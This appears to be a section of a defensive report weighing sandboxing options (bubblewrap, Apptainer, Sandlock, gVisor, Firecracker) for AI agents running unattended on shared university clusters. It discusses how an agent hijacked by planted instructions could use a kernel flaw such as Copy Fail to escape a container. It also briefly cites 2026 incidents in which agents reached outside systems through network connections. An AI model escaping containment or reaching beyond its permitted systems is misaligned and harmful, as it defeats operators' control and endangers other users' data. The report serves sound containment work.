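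| Software | Recorded flaws | Flaws that gave full administrator rights | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | 4 | 0 | 2020 |
| Firejail | 18 | 12 | 2022 |
| Landlock | 0 | 0 | None |
| Apptainer and Singularity | At least 18 | About 4 | 2025 |

The comparison comes from agent_sandbox's documentation and uses the project's own count. The documentation describes the comparison as personal research, not a formal audit, and says some of it may be out of date.

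The bubblewrap row is out of date. In May, Ubuntu's *USN-8288-1* (2026) reported a flaw in bubblewrap's setuid mode that could let a local attacker get around the sandbox's restrictions. In August, Openwall (2026) announced another, which affects every version before 0.12.0 and could cause bubblewrap to create files on the host. An attacker can exploit this second flaw only during sandbox setup, through content tampered with beforehand, so an agent already running inside cannot use it to get out.

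The totals also count flaws that don't affect every user. Several of Apptainer's flaws are in the setuid helper, which the default installation no longer includes, or in the checking of image signatures, which agent_sandbox doesn't do. Landlock has no recorded flaws, but it also does less: it can't hide other processes or block connections to Unix sockets. The comparison advises against using it where an agent must not bypass the job broker.

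The project's criticism of setuid programs is better supported. All twelve of Firejail's most serious flaws came from its setuid design, as did the worst of Apptainer's. This supports choosing bubblewrap over Firejail, but it is a weaker argument against Apptainer in rootless mode, which also runs without a privileged helper.

Bubblewrap and rootless Apptainer depend on the same kernel and the same user namespaces, so a flaw there threatens both. agent_sandbox has one advantage, a default filter that blocks some system calls with a history of trouble. An agent cannot remove the kernel's restrictions in either agent_sandbox or Apptainer, although the agent_sandbox project says this is how it avoids Apptainer's problem with unenforceable limits. Users of a cluster can start an agent without either tool unless the centre prevents it in some other way.

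### Filtering system calls

A program can attack the kernel only through the system calls it can make, so permitting fewer of them exposes fewer flaws. Apptainer supports seccomp filters, which restrict these calls, but applies none by default. According to the explainer that Schneier quotes, defending against Copy Fail required a custom filter, so a general-purpose one might not have helped.

Writing a strict filter is difficult because ordinary software uses many system calls. agent_sandbox allows one call that it would otherwise block, because common machine-learning libraries need it. A filter that is too strict may also break a program only at a rarely used step, possibly when no one is watching.

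*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines such a filter with Landlock. The kernel directly enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a program may read. A separate supervising process handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as which server it is trying to contact. Sandlock can therefore restrict an agent's connections to named servers without an administrator's help, which rootless Apptainer cannot do.

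It can also divide a task into stages with different rights. One stage could read the survey data but have no network access, and another could contact the model but read only the first stage's output. This would provide the separation that sac lacks, but the researcher has to choose the division sensibly, because the second stage can still send out the raw survey records if the first passes them on.

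Sandlock has little effect on speed. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, and a database ran about as fast in it as without any sandbox. Supervising network messages added about 35 microseconds to each exchange, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the restrictions, and all passed. These checks tested expected behaviour, not resistance to a determined attacker, and Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock.

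Sandlock won't start on Linux kernels older than 6.12, so many clusters can't use it yet. Its memory limits work well against accidents, but Wang and Zheng recommend cgroups against a program that tries to exhaust the machine. They also don't count kernel flaws among the threats Sandlock protects against. Filtering system calls makes some of those flaws unreachable, but the permitted calls still go to the shared kernel.

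### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes far fewer kinds of request to the real kernel. An attacker would usually have to break the substitute first. Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and Wang and Zheng add that some build tools do not work well with it. The overnight agent's numerical calculations would probably run at nearly full speed, while installing a compiler, with its thousands of small files, could take noticeably longer.

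A microVM is a virtual machine that leaves out most of the simulated hardware so that it starts quickly. Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent could still use Copy Fail to gain administrator rights inside a microVM, but it would need another flaw to reach the host.

Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

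| Isolation | Start-up time | Where system calls go |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | The host's kernel, after filtering |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail | 30 ms | The host's kernel |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | The virtual machine's own kernel |
| gVisor | 200 ms | A substitute kernel |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | The host's kernel |

They tested the speed of only Sandlock and an ordinary Docker installation, so the other figures are rough. Startup time matters when every command gets a new sandbox, which may happen dozens of times a minute with an agent. For one container that runs all night, even the slowest option adds less than a second. Podala Narasimha describes a Kubernetes project that keeps sandboxes already running to hide the delay.

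For a researcher on a cluster, permission is a bigger obstacle than speed. Firecracker needs KVM, the part of Linux that lets programs use the processor's support for virtual machines, and administrators decide who can use KVM. A researcher who can only run Apptainer as an ordinary user may be unable to get a separate kernel.

### Whether a container is enough

On a cluster, thousands of people can run any program they like on a shared kernel, and the centre relies on that kernel to keep them apart. This supports using an ordinary container for an agent, which can make much the same requests to the kernel as any student's script. If the agent only makes mistakes, the boundary is strong, because an error such as a mistyped folder name doesn't give it control of the kernel.

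akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's survey of the field, also considers ready-made sandboxes potentially sufficient for local coding agents. For tests of hacking ability it calls for several layers of isolation and monitoring, preferably with gVisor among them. The distinction makes sense because those tests reward an agent for finding ways into computers, and a repair job does not.

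Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker completely controls the agent, since nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every planted instruction. Such an attacker needs only one working kernel exploit to escape a container, so on this view agent-written code should run under gVisor or in a virtual machine. Even Wang and Zheng, who present Sandlock as a lighter choice for a developer's own machine, say that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile programs on a system with many users.

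The comparison with other cluster users is also weaker than it looks. Most people are deterred from attacking a university's machines because the university can identify them and close their accounts, but this doesn't deter an attacker who has no account and plants an instruction in a public code repository. An attack also used to require rare expertise, which the model may now supply.

Copy Fail shows how quickly AI can find such flaws. People had overlooked it for almost nine years, but according to the security company Bugcrowd, an AI system from the firm Theori found it in about an hour from a single prompt. The University of Toronto describes the finder as a human researcher assisted by AI, so it is unclear how much the person contributed. Even so, an unattended agent running overnight has well over an hour to search. Bugcrowd advises moving sandboxes for AI-written code to microVMs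 or gVisor.

Defenders can use the same tools, and in this case the fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 April, about four weeks before the flaw became widely known. But distributors were still shipping it after the attack program became public. An agent running in those weeks could have used the published code on a machine that the centre hadn't yet updated, without finding a new flaw itself.

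gVisor and virtual machines also have software flaws, so faster discovery of flaws threatens them too. They still add a layer that an attacker must get through, and administrators can replace that layer without giving up the container's mount list.

In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, agents reached outside systems through network services or open connections. A separate kernel would not have closed those routes. For the overnight repair, the network and the project folder are therefore more likely sources of harm than the kernel. The kernel matters most when the agent reads text from strangers on a machine that also holds other people's confidential data. A researcher who can't use a virtual machine can at least postpone an unattended run until the centre has installed any urgent kernel update.
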